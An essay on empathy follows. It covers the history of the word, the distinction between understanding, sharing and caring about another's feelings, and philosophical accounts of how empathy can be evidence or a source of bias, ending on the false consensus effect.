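# Empathy as evidence and as bias in predicting and caring about other people

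## What the word empathy means

"Empathy" can mean understanding another person's thoughts and feelings, sharing them, or caring about the person who has them. The English word is little more than a century old, but philosophers had long discussed the same capacities under the name "sympathy". Many philosophers have treated empathy as a main source of our knowledge of other people and our kindness to them. Critics argue that it often misleads us about how others feel and directs our concern toward people who are like us or near us. The two sides often mean different things by the word.

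Suppose Joan hears that Peter, who sits at the next desk, has lost his job. She imagines getting a dismissal letter herself, thinks of the rent, and feels her stomach drop. A minute later, she believes that Peter is frightened and will go home early. She also thinks the loss is a heavy blow to him, worse than the pay cut another colleague took last year. She decides to give up her evening to help him with job applications.

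Joan has answered three questions here, and she can get any one of them wrong while getting the others right. The first is what Peter feels and will do, which is a fact about his mind and behaviour. Joan is mistaken if he had been longing to leave and is secretly relieved. The second is how bad the loss is for him, which concerns his welfare. If he is as frightened as she supposes but has a better job within a month, she has read his feelings correctly and overestimated the harm. Her ranking of his loss above the pay cut is an interpersonal comparison of welfare, a judgment that one person is better off, or gains or loses more, than another. The third is how much Joan cares, which is a fact about her. A colleague who disliked Peter could agree with her about his fear and the harm, and still care less.

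### Dictionary senses

Current dictionary definitions mostly concern what the other person feels. Merriam-Webster's main sense of *empathy* combines understanding another's feelings and thoughts with "vicariously experiencing" them. Dictionary.com's British definition of *empathy*, taken from the Collins English Dictionary, is "the power of understanding and imaginatively entering into another person's feelings", which includes the method, imagination, as well as the result. The American Heritage Dictionary's entry for *empathy* likewise pairs understanding someone's perspective with sharing their emotional state. Psychologists' reference works differ little. The 2009 edition of Andrew Colman's dictionary of psychology defines empathy as the capacity to understand and enter into another person's feelings, or to experience something from that person's point of view. Cuff, Brown and colleagues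 (2014) collected Colman's definition and forty-two others in *Empathy*.

All of these definitions combine understanding with vicarious experience, but Joan could have either without the other. She could understand that Peter is frightened because he told her so, and feel nothing. She could also feel frightened on his behalf when he isn't frightened. "Understanding" implies that Joan is right about Peter, since she can't understand that he is frightened if he isn't. "Vicariously experiencing" describes her own state, which may or may not match his.

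The definitions of empathy don't cover what the other person will do next, or how well or badly things are going for them. People have to infer the behaviour or the harm from the feeling. The definitions also leave out caring, which Merriam-Webster's editors assign to related words. They define sympathy as sincere concern for someone in difficulty, and compassion as shared feeling plus a desire to relieve the distress. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, for whom compassion means "I give your concern weight". Everyday usage is looser and can include caring. One example sentence in the same entry describes a bully who "shows a lack of empathy", which surely means that the bully does not care, since bullying effectively takes some understanding of the victim's feelings.

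The general dictionaries all record a second, older sense. Merriam-Webster defines it as the imaginative projection of one's own state into an object, so that the object seems to be filled with it. Dictionary.com's example sentence is about a great painting that becomes "a mirror of the self". A person who empathises in this sense may learn nothing about the object, because the feeling they find in it is their own.

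### From sympathy to Einfühlung to empathy

Before the twentieth century, English writers had only the word sympathy for what is now called empathy. David Hume, in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), wrote that "the minds of men are mirrors to one another", and he used sympathy for the process by which feelings pass from one person to another. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), gave imagination a larger role. In his account, a spectator imagines himself in the sufferer's situation and feels some of what he would feel there. Both held that we sympathize more with people close to us and that moral judgment has to correct for this.

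The German noun *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", was a term in the study of art. Historians commonly credit it to Robert Vischer, who used it in 1873 for the way viewers lend their own bodily feelings to the shapes they look at, though a University of Pittsburgh reference page reports an earlier use by the philosopher Hermann Lotze in 1858. Theodor Lipps (1851–1914) turned the idea into a general theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* summarizes. Lipps thought that looking at an object sets off inner processes like those that go with moving one's own body. Because viewers are attending to the object, they experience these processes as if they were in it. The object looks beautiful if the processes feel life-affirming and ugly if they don't. Lipps then applied the account to people. He argued that someone who sees an angry face has an unnoticed tendency to imitate it,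 and so sees the anger in the face. He built a theory of how we know other minds on this idea.

The word "empathy", in the sense that matters here, is usually dated to 1909, when Edward Titchener, an English psychologist working in the United States, offered it as a translation of *Einfühlung*. He reported that he did not merely see gravity, modesty and pride but could "feel or act them in the mind's muscles". Levine's *"Empathy" is a new word. Do we need it?* quotes the sentence from the Oxford English Dictionary. The Pittsburgh page dates the coinage to 1904. The Oxford dictionary also has an "empathy" from 1895, now obsolete, which meant a kind of nervous energy that went with a feeling.

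At that time the word had little to do with kindness. Greiner's paper *1909* explains that it stood for a mixture of mental effort and bodily feeling that theorists thought typical of aesthetic experience, although several already extended it to our experience of other people. Early laboratory work dealt with objects. The historian Susan Lanzoni, quoted by Merriam-Webster's editors, describes a subject who imagined a bunch of grapes and felt "a cool, juicy feeling all over".

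The modern meaning of empathy, the ability to understand and appreciate another person's feelings, took over around the middle of the twentieth century. The Oxford English Dictionary's first example of it is from a psychology journal of 1946. Philip Durkin, the dictionary's deputy chief editor, described the change in its *Release notes* of March 2014. The supplements of 1933 and 1972 still treated empathy as a technical term for "projecting one's personality into (and so fully comprehending) the object of contemplation". The words "and so" imply that a person who projects himself into something thereby comprehends it. Whether that is true matters little when the object is a painting, but a person who projects himself into a colleague who has just lost his job can misunderstand him in a way the colleague will notice.

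Psychologists now use a separate word, projection, for attributing one's own feelings, beliefs or preferences to another person without adjusting for differences. Projection used to be the whole meaning of empathy, but is now considered one of the ways in which empathy fails.

### Five states that share the name

Cuff and colleagues found their forty-three definitions by following references from one English-language article to the next, so the definitions are a sample. They class eight as purely affective (empathy is a feeling), six as purely cognitive (empathy is a kind of understanding), and seventeen as both. Eleven blur the line between empathy and sympathy. In *These Things Called Empathy*, the psychologist Daniel Batson draws a stronger conclusion from the same inconsistent usage, that the word applies to more than half a dozen psychological states. He holds that these states are related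 but are not parts of a single thing in the way that belief and feeling might be parts of one attitude.

Five of these states matter most, and all five can occur in a single scene. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is the funeral of a friend's child. In *emotional contagion*, you walk in and start to feel sad because the people there are sad, just as you might arrive at a party in a neutral mood and become cheerful because others are. You don't need to be aware of where the feeling comes from, and you experience it as your own. A newborn that cries because another newborn is crying is probably a case of emotional contagion, since infants that young cannot properly tell themselves from others.

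Then you look at the father and feel sad in a different way, knowing that the grief is his and that yours comes from it. This is *affective sharing*, which means feeling an emotion like another person's because they feel it, while knowing that it is theirs. Many philosophers add that the two emotions must be about the same thing. A mourner who weeps because the service reminds her of her own mother's death feels something very like the father's grief, but she has stopped attending to him and is grieving for her mother.

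You may also think about what the parents will face when they get home and pass the child's room. That is *perspective taking*, imagining another person's situation and point of view, and it can happen with or without the feeling. Funeral directors, for example, presumably do it often and stay composed.

*Empathic concern* is feeling for the parents and wanting things to go better for them. It is also called sympathy or compassion, though some writers reserve compassion for serious misfortunes. Concern is a different emotion from the grief that prompts it. The usual formula, which Cuff and colleagues take from the psychologists Grit Hein and Tania Singer, is that affective sharing is "feeling as" the other person and concern is "feeling for" them. Concern does not require affective sharing, and recognising without emotion that someone is in need may be enough to produce it.

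Finally, you might be upset for yourself. The occasion is painful, you had important things to do that day, and you would like to leave. Psychologists call this *personal distress*. Another person's suffering causes it, as it causes concern, but the distress is about oneself. It can develop from affective sharing when the shared feeling becomes so strong that the observer has no attention left for the sufferer.

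Affective sharing and perspective taking may give Joan evidence of what Peter feels. Contagion could in principle do so too, but a person who has merely caught a mood does not know that it is evidence of anything outside herself. Empathic concern is part of the answer to Joan's question of how much she cares. Personal distress is evidence only about Joan herself, though an onlooker may mistake it for concern, since a distressed person looks upset and sometimes helps to relieve her own distress.

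According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, the states are hard to separate in practice because they tend to occur together. Some evidence suggests that they are nonetheless distinct. Cuff and colleagues cite research in which autistic people often appeared to have difficulty identifying what others feel but shared feelings to an average degree, while people with psychopathic traits showed the reverse. They also cite brain-imaging studies that link the two capacities to different regions. These findings help distinguish understanding a feeling from sharing it, but they do much less to distinguish either from concern.

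Definitions of empathy may be converging. *To empathize with a group or an individual?* summarizes a recent review of reviews that found four overlapping elements in the literature: understanding another person, feeling, sharing in the other's world, and keeping oneself distinct from the other. Empathic concern is not on the list, so a study that measures empathy by those four elements may leave out what most people have in mind when they ask for more empathy in the world.

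How much affective sharing can tell us about welfare depends partly on how closely the feelings must match. Some philosophers require the observer's emotion to closely resemble the other person's. The psychologist Martin Hoffman requires only that it fit the other person's situation better than the observer's own. Suppose a child is playing happily, unaware that doctors have found a serious illness, and an adult who knows about it feels sad while watching. The adult is empathising on Hoffman's definition but not on the stricter one, because the child is not sad. Her sadness is a poor guide to what the child feels that afternoon but a fairly good guide to how the child's life is going. She will still score poorly on a test that measures only whether feelings match.

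### Imagining oneself and imagining the other

Perspective taking covers two exercises. *What is Sympathy?* calls them "self-imagining", which is imagining what one would experience in the other's situation, and "other-imagining", which is imagining what the other person is experiencing. Joan did the first when she pictured herself opening the letter. She kept her own rent, temperament and attachment to the job, and changed only the event. To imagine what Peter is experiencing, she would have to use what she knows of him, for example that he is sixty-one, has a pension, and has talked since spring about leaving to build boats. If she did, she might well feel relief instead of a sinking stomach.

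Adam Smith described two ways of imagining what another person feels. He opens *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* by claiming that, because we do not directly experience what others feel, we form an idea of it by imagining what we would feel in their situation. Near the end of the book, he gives a different account of consoling a man whose only son has died. The consoler imagines what he would suffer if he really were the bereaved man, with that man's character as well as his circumstances, rather than what he would suffer if he kept his own character and profession and lost a son.

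Imagining oneself in another person's situation differs from imagining being that person mostly in how much information it needs. Imagining oneself requires knowing almost nothing beyond the event, so it is quick and possible even with strangers, but it is open to projection wherever the two people differ. Tomasik's *First-Person vs. Third-Person Empathy* links this kind of error to the "typical mind fallacy", the assumption that other minds work like one's own. Imagining being the other person requires knowledge of them, and someone who lacks it will fill the gaps from her own mind, so there is no sharp line between the two. Joan may consider Peter's pension but forget his temperament, or consider both and still assume without noticing that he dreads job interviews as she does.

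Brain imaging provides slight evidence that the two exercises differ in kind. Cuff and colleagues describe a 2006 study in which people watching others' experiences showed more activity in the relevant brain areas when they took a self-perspective than when they took the other's. This fits the idea that imagining oneself produces a stronger feeling, but it doesn't show which exercise leads to more accurate beliefs.

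Joan could also ask Peter. Learning another person's view by asking them or hearing their report is called perspective getting, and most definitions of empathy exclude it. Merriam-Webster's medical definition, for example, limits empathy to feelings that the other person has not fully communicated explicitly. The American Psychological Association's dictionary, quoted in Vrtička's *Perspective taking*, defines perspective taking more broadly, as looking at a situation from any viewpoint different from one's usual one. This leaves open whose character one brings to that viewpoint and how one learned about it.

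### Two senses of bias

Like empathy, the word *bias* has two meanings, one concerning fairness between people and the other concerning truth. Merriam-Webster defines it in one sense as an inclination of outlook, especially a prejudice, and in another, statistical sense as the deviation of an estimate's expected value from the quantity it estimates. The American Heritage Dictionary likewise distinguishes an inclination that inhibits impartial judgment from an error that comes from systematically favouring some outcomes.

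In the sense that concerns belief, bias is *systematic error*, meaning that estimates miss the truth in a consistent direction. A person can be wrong often without being biased. Suppose that on four occasions the true severity of a friend's trouble is 7 on a ten-point scale. Someone who guesses 5, 9, 6 and 8 is wrong every time, but her guesses average 7, so she has no bias. If another person guesses 5, 5, 4 and 6, the average is 5 and the bias is minus 2. Collecting more of the second person's guesses will not help, because they will still centre on the wrong number.

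*Unequal concern*, the sense that applies to caring, means giving equal interests unequal weight because of who has them. A father who cares more about his own daughter's broken arm than about a stranger's is showing unequal concern. Whether he is doing anything wrong is a question in moral philosophy that the definition doesn't settle.

Systematic error and unequal concern can each occur without the other. Suppose Joan's firm has dismissed thirty people and puts her in charge of a hardship fund for them. She gives everyone's interests equal weight, but she judges each case by imagining herself in it. Because she has savings, no children and a trade that is in demand, she thinks of losing a job as a bad few weeks. She therefore underestimates the hardship in all thirty cases and asks for too small a fund.

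Suppose that she has read thirty honest accounts of what the loss has meant, and that Peter and a man in another building, whom she has never met, are equally badly off. She knows this, but she spends three evenings helping Peter and none helping the stranger, so her concern is unequal even though her beliefs are accurate.

Underestimating a person's loss and caring less about that person are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same conduct. Suppose the priority Joan gives a person is the weight she puts on his interests multiplied by her estimate of his loss, and that Peter and a stranger have each suffered a loss of 6. If she gives both men a weight of 1 but estimates the stranger's loss at 3, because she can read less from his face on a video call, Peter's priority is 6 and the stranger's is 3. If she estimates both losses correctly but gives the stranger half the weight, the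 priorities are again 6 and 3. An observer who sees only whom Joan helps cannot tell which has happened. Better information about the stranger would help in the first case but not in the second, where she already estimates his loss correctly. To tell the cases apart, someone has to ask Joan how much she thinks each man has lost and compare her answers with what the men report.

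## How sharing a feeling could give knowledge of another mind

Joan's belief that Peter is frightened may be true without being knowledge. She may have guessed, or she may assume that everyone feels as she does and happen to be right about him. If she does know, something must connect her belief with Peter's state of mind, and she relies in large part on a sinking feeling in her own stomach. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about how one person's feeling could be evidence about another person.

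### The argument from analogy

The simplest account treats the connection as an inference. It assumes that each of us knows our own mind directly and has to work out other people's from their behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which associates the argument with John Stuart Mill, divides it into four steps. For Joan and Peter they would be:

1. Peter has turned pale and his hands are shaking.
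2. When Joan turns pale and shakes, fear is the cause.
3. Peter's behaviour resembles Joan's, so its mental cause must resemble hers too.
4. Fear is therefore the cause of Peter's behaviour.

The third step generalises from one person to everybody else, which is weak evidence. Lipps saw a deeper problem in his 1907 essay, *The knowledge of other egos*. He doubted, first, that Joan could know the second step in the form the argument needs. She can see Peter's face, but she has not seen her own when she was afraid, unless she was standing at a mirror. She has felt her muscles tighten, which is nothing like seeing a face. Lipps concluded that people learn what their own anger looks like from the faces of others, whereas the analogy assumes the reverse. This is the least damaging of his points, since a frightened person hears her own voice tremble much as she hears someone else's, and anyone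 can now watch herself on video.

He also argued that the inference assumes what it is meant to prove. Until Joan has drawn it, she is entitled to see only an oddly shaped physical object whose surface has changed colour, not a colleague at the next desk. If she already takes the object for a person who is expressing something, she does not need the inference to know that there is a mind there.

Lipps's most original objection is that if Joan has found pallor together with her own fear, the most she can expect when she meets pallor again is to feel afraid again. He compares her to someone who has several times seen a stove and felt heat in her hand. If that person now sees a similar stove and feels nothing, she concludes that stoves sometimes go with the sensation and sometimes don't, not that a sensation of heat exists over there and merely isn't hers. By the same reasoning, if Joan sees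 Peter turn pale and feels nothing, she should conclude that pallor sometimes occurs without fear. To think that Peter is afraid, she already needs the idea of a fear that she does not feel.

The charge of circularity and the stove example are both objections to analogy as an account of how people come to believe that others have minds at all. Joan already believes that Peter has a mind and wants to know what he is thinking or feeling today. An inference from her own case could still help her with that if she and Peter are enough alike.

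Lipps thought that an observer sees anger in a face because she has an unnoticed urge to imitate it. His theory faces the same objection he raised against analogy, because the anger that imitation arouses is the observer's own, just as the remembered anger was. Lipps does not explain how she gets from her own anger to someone else's, or why "feeling into" a face is more than projection. *Empathy, Embodiment and Interpersonal Understanding* (Zahavi, 2010) cites a complaint by the philosopher Edith Stein, who wrote her own study of empathy a decade after Lipps's essay, that he had explained why an experience occurs in the observer but not how the observer understands the other person. Ludwig Wittgenstein later traced the difficulty to an assumption behind both the analogy and imitation accounts, that people learn what "fear" means purely by having it. If that were so, an observer could make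 no sense of a fear she does not have, and neither inference nor imitation would help her.

### Using one's own mind as a model

In the 1980s the philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman revived the idea that we understand others by reproducing their mental states in ourselves. They proposed that people often do this by simulation, using their own minds as models of other people's. *Simulation Theory*, an encyclopedia article, describes how Joan might use simulation to predict whether Peter will come to the office party on Friday.

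Joan starts by pretending to be in Peter's situation, with the beliefs and wishes she thinks he has. He has lost his job, everyone at the party will have heard, and he hates pity. She does not come to believe that she has lost her own job. She then lets her mind react to the pretence as it would to the real situation. She feels reluctant to go and makes a pretend decision to stay at home. Simulation theorists describe her decision-making as running "off-line" because she doesn't act on the decision. Meanwhile, she has to hold back whatever in her own mind Peter does not share, which philosophers call "quarantine". Joan wants to go on Friday because an old friend will be there, and if that wish slips into the exercise, the resulting decision will mix her wishes with his. Finally, she recognises the result as reluctance, attributes it to Peter, and predicts that he will stay away.

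Joan could make the same prediction without feeling any reluctance herself. She might believe that people who have suffered a public setback tend to avoid gatherings where they would have to explain it, note that Peter has suffered one, and conclude that he will do the same. Philosophers call the view that we mostly work this way the "theory theory". It holds that ordinary people have an informal theory of how beliefs, wishes and feelings lead to one another and to action. Relying on such a theory takes a great deal of information about minds, much more than simulation does, because someone who simulates can try things out on her own mind.

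Daniel Dennett doubted that the two methods differ. If he imagines being a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on how much he knows about the physics of bridges, and he saw no reason why imagining another person should be different. Goldman replied that some simulations do rely on theory, but others use a process similar to the one being simulated. A mind doesn't work like a bridge, so a person imagining being a bridge has to rely on physics. Joan's mind works roughly as Peter's does, so she can use it to predict his response without a theory of how it works. Similarly, a cook can taste the soup to judge whether the guests will find it too salty, without a theory of taste.

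Goldman's reply also implies that, for a simulation to be accurate, the pretend beliefs and wishes must resemble Peter's, and so must the process that works on them. This requirement brings back something like the third step of the argument from analogy. Gordon saw this problem and proposed that Joan infers nothing from herself to Peter. Instead she recentres her imagination on him, as an actor does with a part, so that "I" means Peter during the exercise. But Joan does not literally become Peter, as *Simulation Theory* points out, and at some point she must form a belief about him. Simulation therefore still depends on a likeness between people, though Joan can test that likeness by making predictions and counting how often they come true.

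The best evidence that people simulate comes from how they recognise emotions in faces. Goldman and Chandra Sripada surveyed findings on patients with brain damage who no longer experience fear, disgust or anger normally. Patients with a deficit in one of these emotions also had particular trouble recognising it in other people's faces, although they still understood what the emotion was. If recognising disgust took only a theory of disgust, patients who no longer felt disgust normally should still have been able to recognise it. The findings suggest that feeling plays a part in reading faces. They provide little evidence about how people work out others' beliefs and decisions, which seems to involve different areas of the brain.

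Brain imaging also shows that some of the same areas are active when we observe another person's action or emotion as when we act or feel the emotion ourselves. Researchers disagree about what this overlap means, and some argue that the mirroring depends on already understanding the other person and doesn't produce that understanding. According to the neuroscientist Jean Decety, the response to another's pain reflects threat and a tendency to withdraw, not what the pain feels like. If he is right, an onlooker who winces has evidence that something bad is happening to the other person but little evidence of how it feels.

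Simulation is weakest when someone uses it to infer a motive from an action. Spaulding's *Cognitive Empathy* uses the example of Edward Snowden, who gave journalists thousands of classified documents about American surveillance programmes in 2013. An observer can imagine releasing the documents out of patriotism, the reason Snowden gave. But indefinitely many other combinations of beliefs and wishes would have led her to do the same thing, and by simulation alone she can't choose between them or know when to stop looking. She needs information about Snowden, his work and the law. Someone who relies only on theory has the opposite problem, because she has to sort through a huge number of generalisations and check which of them apply, fast enough to hold a conversation. Most writers on the subject now accept that people use both simulation and theory.

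### Seeing what someone feels

Simulation and the theory theory both assume that other people's minds are hidden and that we have to reach them indirectly. Zahavi rejects this assumption, following the phenomenologists, early twentieth-century philosophers who tried to describe experience as it presents itself before any theory. One of them, Max Scheler, held that we are "directly acquainted with another person's joy in his laughter" and with his shame in his blushing. In his view, we see an ashamed man, without first inferring his shame from his reddening skin, and it takes effort to see only the skin.

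The phenomenologists' case against Lipps also applies to Goldman. Scheler observed that we can tell from a dog's wagging tail that it is glad to see us, though we have no tail to wag. Edmund Husserl asked whether anyone has to become furious to recognise the fury in an attacker's face. The victim normally feels fear, because she has already recognised the fury. For imitation to explain how she recognised it, she would have had to become furious first.

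Stein and Husserl accepted the obvious objection that nobody perceives another person's distress as that person does. In Stein's example, a friend tells me that he has lost his mother, and I am aware of his distress "in" his pained face. I am not aware of it as I am aware of the colour of his shirt, or as he is aware of it. Husserl added that if I had the same access to his experiences as he has, they would be mine. Zahavi concludes that this difference in access is not a defect, since it is part of what makes the mind I encounter someone else's. He also doesn't think the possibility of deception counts against the view that we perceive other people's feelings, since we still see a straight oar when it looks bent in water.

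The patients who lost both the experience of an emotion and the ability to recognise it are hard to explain on this view, because it gives the observer's own feeling no role. A defender could answer that the damaged brain area helps make perception possible, as the optic nerve does, without its activity being a step in anyone's reasoning. *Direct perception and simulation*, a paper on Stein, also raises the possibility that the two sides use the word "empathy" for different phenomena.

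Even if Scheler is right, perception accounts for only a small part of what Joan believes. The sociologist Alfred Schutz, whom Zahavi also discusses, accepted that an onlooker can in a sense see the effort of a man chopping wood, but ridiculed the idea that she can see why he is chopping it. To learn why, she may have to imagine having his goal, remember having had a similar one, or use what she knows about woodcutters. Similarly, Joan can perhaps see that Peter is frightened, but not whether he is frightened about the rent or about telling his father.

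### Hempel's objection and the argument from relevance

Philosophers of history and social science have long disputed whether imagination can justify a belief about someone's reasons. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and the conditions that came before it. Those conditions can include motives and beliefs, such as a speculator's wish to avoid a loss and his belief that selling will avoid it. Hempel and Oppenheim distinguished theoretical understanding, which shows that an event is a case of some general regularity, from a feeling of "empathic familiarity". They argued that empathy may help a scientist think of a hypothesis, but that it is not necessary for a sound explanation, because general principles can sometimes predict the behaviour of psychotic people or members of distant cultures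 whom the scientist cannot empathise with at all. Nor is it sufficient, because a scientist can feel strong empathy with someone and misjudge him completely.

Their most telling example came from the philosopher Edgar Zilsel. If a town has been bombed for months, we can understand its people's morale collapsing as easily as we can understand them becoming defiant. Imagining ourselves in their place makes either outcome seem natural, so it gives us no reason to believe one happened rather than the other.

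Evidence should shift the odds between two hypotheses according to how much likelier it is under one than under the other. If an observer would feel that she understood the townspeople nine times in ten whether they had collapsed or held out, the ratio is one and her feeling should leave the odds unchanged. But if she simulates before she knows the outcome, and predicts collapse for eight in ten of the towns that do collapse and only four in ten of those that don't, her prediction of collapse should double the odds. Zilsel's example is therefore much more damaging to explanations that people think of after the event than to predictions that they commit to beforehand. Hempel could answer that in such a case it is the record of success that justifies the prediction. That is true, but our trust in a thermometer is justified in the same way, and we still learn the temperature by reading one.

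The philosopher of history William Dray defended empathy in another way. He argued that to explain an action is to show that it was appropriate from the agent's point of view, and that this doesn't depend on laws. Hempel replied that this shows at most why the person should have acted that way, and leaves open why they did. Karsten Stueber, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia entry summarises, accepts this reply and agrees that such explanations rely on generalisations. But he argues that empathy is still needed, developing ideas from Heal and the philosopher R. G. Collingwood.

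Stueber argues that when we explain an action by someone's beliefs and wishes, we mean that they were his reasons, not just causes of his movements. Whether a belief is a reason for an action depends on what else the person thinks. Peter's belief that the firm next door is hiring is a reason for him to telephone it, unless he also thinks that it treats its staff badly, or has promised his wife that they will move to the coast. Any of his thoughts might matter in this way, and nobody has written general rules that pick out the ones that do. Philosophers call this the frame problem. People constantly solve it in their own thinking without rules, so to tell which of Peter's thoughts bear on his decision, Joan has to take them on in imagination and think the matter through. Stueber concludes that this re-enactment plays a part in justifying explanations as well as in suggesting them.

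The argument is persuasive about how people actually judge relevance, and it explains why a list of facts about someone so often fails to make his behaviour intelligible. It is a weaker answer to Zilsel's example, because re-enactment can show that one belief would be an intelligible reason for surrender and another for defiance, but not which belief moved the townspeople. Re-enactment also depends on the assumption that what strikes Joan as relevant would strike Peter as relevant. With some people it fails altogether. An observer may know what motives a school shooter professed and still be unable to see how they could have been anyone's reasons. She then has to fall back on the kind of knowledge Hempel preferred, for example that people who are isolated or depressed sometimes do such things.

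### Steinberg's epistemic case

*An Epistemic Case for Empathy* (Steinberg, 2014) argues that people's interest in judging well gives them reasons to empathise, apart from any moral reasons. For Steinberg, an empathiser must re-enact the other person's feeling and apprehend it as a re-enactment, so that she could attribute it to the other person. Together these conditions come close to affective sharing. Someone who recoils while watching a friend happily eat Turkish delight meets neither condition, because he is only imagining eating it himself. Steinberg supports the conditions with the contrast between autistic people and psychopaths, although researchers dispute the picture of autism this relies on. He also allows empathy with future and hypothetical feelings, so a man who eats his wife's slice of pie while she is at the gym can't excuse himself by saying that she wasn't thinking about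 pie at the time.

Steinberg claims that, in practice, people seldom take in all the detail a feeling carries unless they share it. He does not rely on the stronger view, which he calls "exclusivism", that empathy is the only way to learn certain facts. For example, someone who knows that a friend is exhausted after running a marathon may seem to miss something if she doesn't feel what this exhaustion is like for him now. Steinberg doubts that there are facts that only experience can reveal. If there are, nobody can state them, and even some philosophers who believe in them have concluded that they have no effects on anything, so they are poor support for the claim that empathy improves our judgment.

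Steinberg's argument rests on two properties of information. Information is *relevant* if it would change the weight of a person's reasons for doing something. It is *user-friendly* to the extent that its form helps the person act on it. A soft chime and a loud alarm give a traveller the same relevant fact, that it is time to get up for a flight, but the alarm is more user-friendly because the traveller may sleep through the chime. Steinberg argues that we want to base our judgments on reliable and relevant information, that facts about our own future feelings and other people's present ones are often relevant, and that we give such facts too little weight when we know them without feeling anything. Empathy helps to correct this error by supplying the feeling.

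The allergy example illustrates the correction in one person. A man with a moderate allergy to almonds loves Amaretto cookies, which contain them. He eats a handful even though he knows he will regret it. Steinberg suggests that if the man had felt in advance what it would be like to break out in hives, the feeling might have been strong enough to compete with the smell of the cookies. Steinberg draws support from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who found that patients with damage to a part of the frontal lobes that matters for emotion made worse choices in a card game they wanted to win, even when they consciously understood the same information as other players.

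One objection is that nearly everyone cares about his own future but some people don't care about others, so facts about other people's feelings aren't relevant to them. Steinberg replies that most people do care, at least enough not to want to overlook how they affect others, and that they rarely notice when they do overlook it. He gives the example of Ruben, who has eaten many times at Mario's pizza shop but never at its new rival, Perfect Slice. A friend whose taste he trusts lists everything that is better about the new pizza, but Ruben still insists that Mario's must be best. He can imagine one pizza vividly and the other hardly at all, so he can't judge which is better. Steinberg argues that, likewise, a person who hasn't empathised with someone can't judge how much weight that person's perspective deserves.

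Another worry is that a person who felt everyone's troubles would be unable to function. Steinberg agrees that this can happen, and that nurses and aid workers sometimes have good reason to restrain their empathy. But he thinks that most people, most of the time, are nowhere near that point and will usually get some warning if they approach it. He concludes that we should presume in favour of empathy but allow exceptions, just as a diabetic sensibly avoids dwelling on how good a chocolate sundae would taste.

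Steinberg's argument supports the vividness of empathy much better than its accuracy. He introduces relevance by "leaving the question of reliability aside", and his examples show why this matters. The man with the allergy already knows about the hives but lacks a motive as strong as his belief. A loud alarm is useful only if it is set to the right time, and it is just as loud when set to the wrong one. If Joan vividly feels a fear that Peter doesn't have, the feeling will move her to act on a mistake. Steinberg can say that she is then not empathising, since his second condition requires her to be more or less right about Peter's state. But this makes accuracy part of the definition, and Joan cannot tell from her feeling whether she has met that condition.

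The pizza example has a similar limit, because Ruben solves his problem by eating a slice of the new pizza. Someone who tries to empathise has to imagine the other person's experience from her own, much as Ruben would if he tried to imagine Perfect Slice by thinking hard about Mario's. Steinberg accepts that imagining an experience is no substitute for sharing it. His political example also fits this reading. Community forestry groups in India and Nepal excluded women from their decisions, then restricted the use of common forests without foreseeing the effects on women's health and workload. The groups also lost the women's knowledge of how much use the forest could bear, which they had because they gathered most of the firewood. The women could have told the groups this, but Steinberg's case for empathy is that speaking would have done little good if the listeners went on discounting what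 they said.

Vividly imagining someone's feeling can still lead indirectly to a more accurate view of them. Steinberg notes that re-enacting a feeling helps keep one's attention on the person who has it, and someone who is paying attention is more likely to notice that she has misread the other person. If Joan's imagined fear makes her look more closely at Peter and ask how he is, she will probably learn more about him than a colleague who felt nothing and went back to work.

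### Knowing an experience one has never had

All of these accounts assume that the observer can draw on something in her own mind. Two thought experiments consider what happens when she can't. In 1974 the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat. A person can imagine having webbed arms and poor sight and hanging upside down all day, but at best she is imagining how she would find a bat's life. Nagel thought humans cannot imagine what it is like for the bat, because they lack the physical equipment to have a bat's experiences. He was more hopeful about understanding other humans, and Steinberg points out that he named empathy as one way to grasp their point of view.

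In 1982 Frank Jackson described Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She can learn everything science can teach about colour vision, but it seems that she doesn't know what it is like to see red. It seems to follow that she can't empathise with someone who is looking at a tomato, though she can predict that he will call it red and can explain what is happening in his eyes and brain. Anybody can pretend for a moment to believe that the earth is flat without ever having believed it, but a person who had never been afraid could know that someone else is afraid, and even what he is likely to do, without knowing how it feels to him.

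Fear is common enough that this rarely matters, but the problem returns with larger experiences. Someone who has never been a soldier in war seems to be in Mary's position with respect to those who have. The philosopher Laurie Paul argues that people without children cannot rationally decide whether to become parents because they cannot know what it would be like, even though they are trying to predict their own minds.

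Several recent writers answer that this sets the standard too high. Nobody who empathises becomes the other person, so empathy cannot require having exactly his experience. They hold that knowledge of what an experience is like comes in degrees, which depend on what the empathiser has been through and how much she resembles the other person. Mary has no colour experience to start from, whereas a childless adult has been tired, has loved people, and has perhaps been responsible for a younger brother. She can combine these experiences, strengthen some in imagination and remove what doesn't fit. The philosopher Íngrid Vendrell Ferran and others call this "empathic scaffolding".

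People have to rely largely on testimony to imagine an experience they have not had. A parent can tell a childless adult that the worry does not stop when the child is asleep, and the listener, who might not have guessed this, can add it to what she imagines. The philosopher Yuri Cath calls knowledge from testimony a "silver standard", below having had the experience but well above knowing nothing of it. Learning this way combines perspective getting with perspective taking, since the reports supply facts about the other person's life and the listener imagines from them something of what it is like to live it. Speakers can also correct a listener who has misunderstood, but only while they are alive. This is one reason archivists have filmed as many Holocaust survivors as they could, so that later listeners would have the survivors' own accounts to imagine from.

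## When one's own reaction is good evidence about someone else

Joan's picture of Peter's fear comes largely from her own fear, so its value as evidence depends on how alike they are. Her reaction to losing a job, real or imagined, is one observation of how people react to job loss. One observation is weak evidence, but someone who knows nothing else should still take it into account.

### A sample of one

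Psychologists at first treated this use of oneself as a mistake. Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport noticed in 1931 that students who admitted to more cheating in an exam expected more cheating from others. Ross, Greene and House named the pattern in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977). They asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent", and to estimate how many others would agree to do it. Those who agreed gave higher estimates than those who refused. The pattern is easy to reproduce. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, in *False Consensus Effect*, describe a 1985 analysis that pooled 115 tests and found an effect of moderate size. In an example from the blog Data Colada, 42% of shoppers had bought laundry detergent. The buyers thought 69% of other people had bought some, and the non-buyers thought 29% had.

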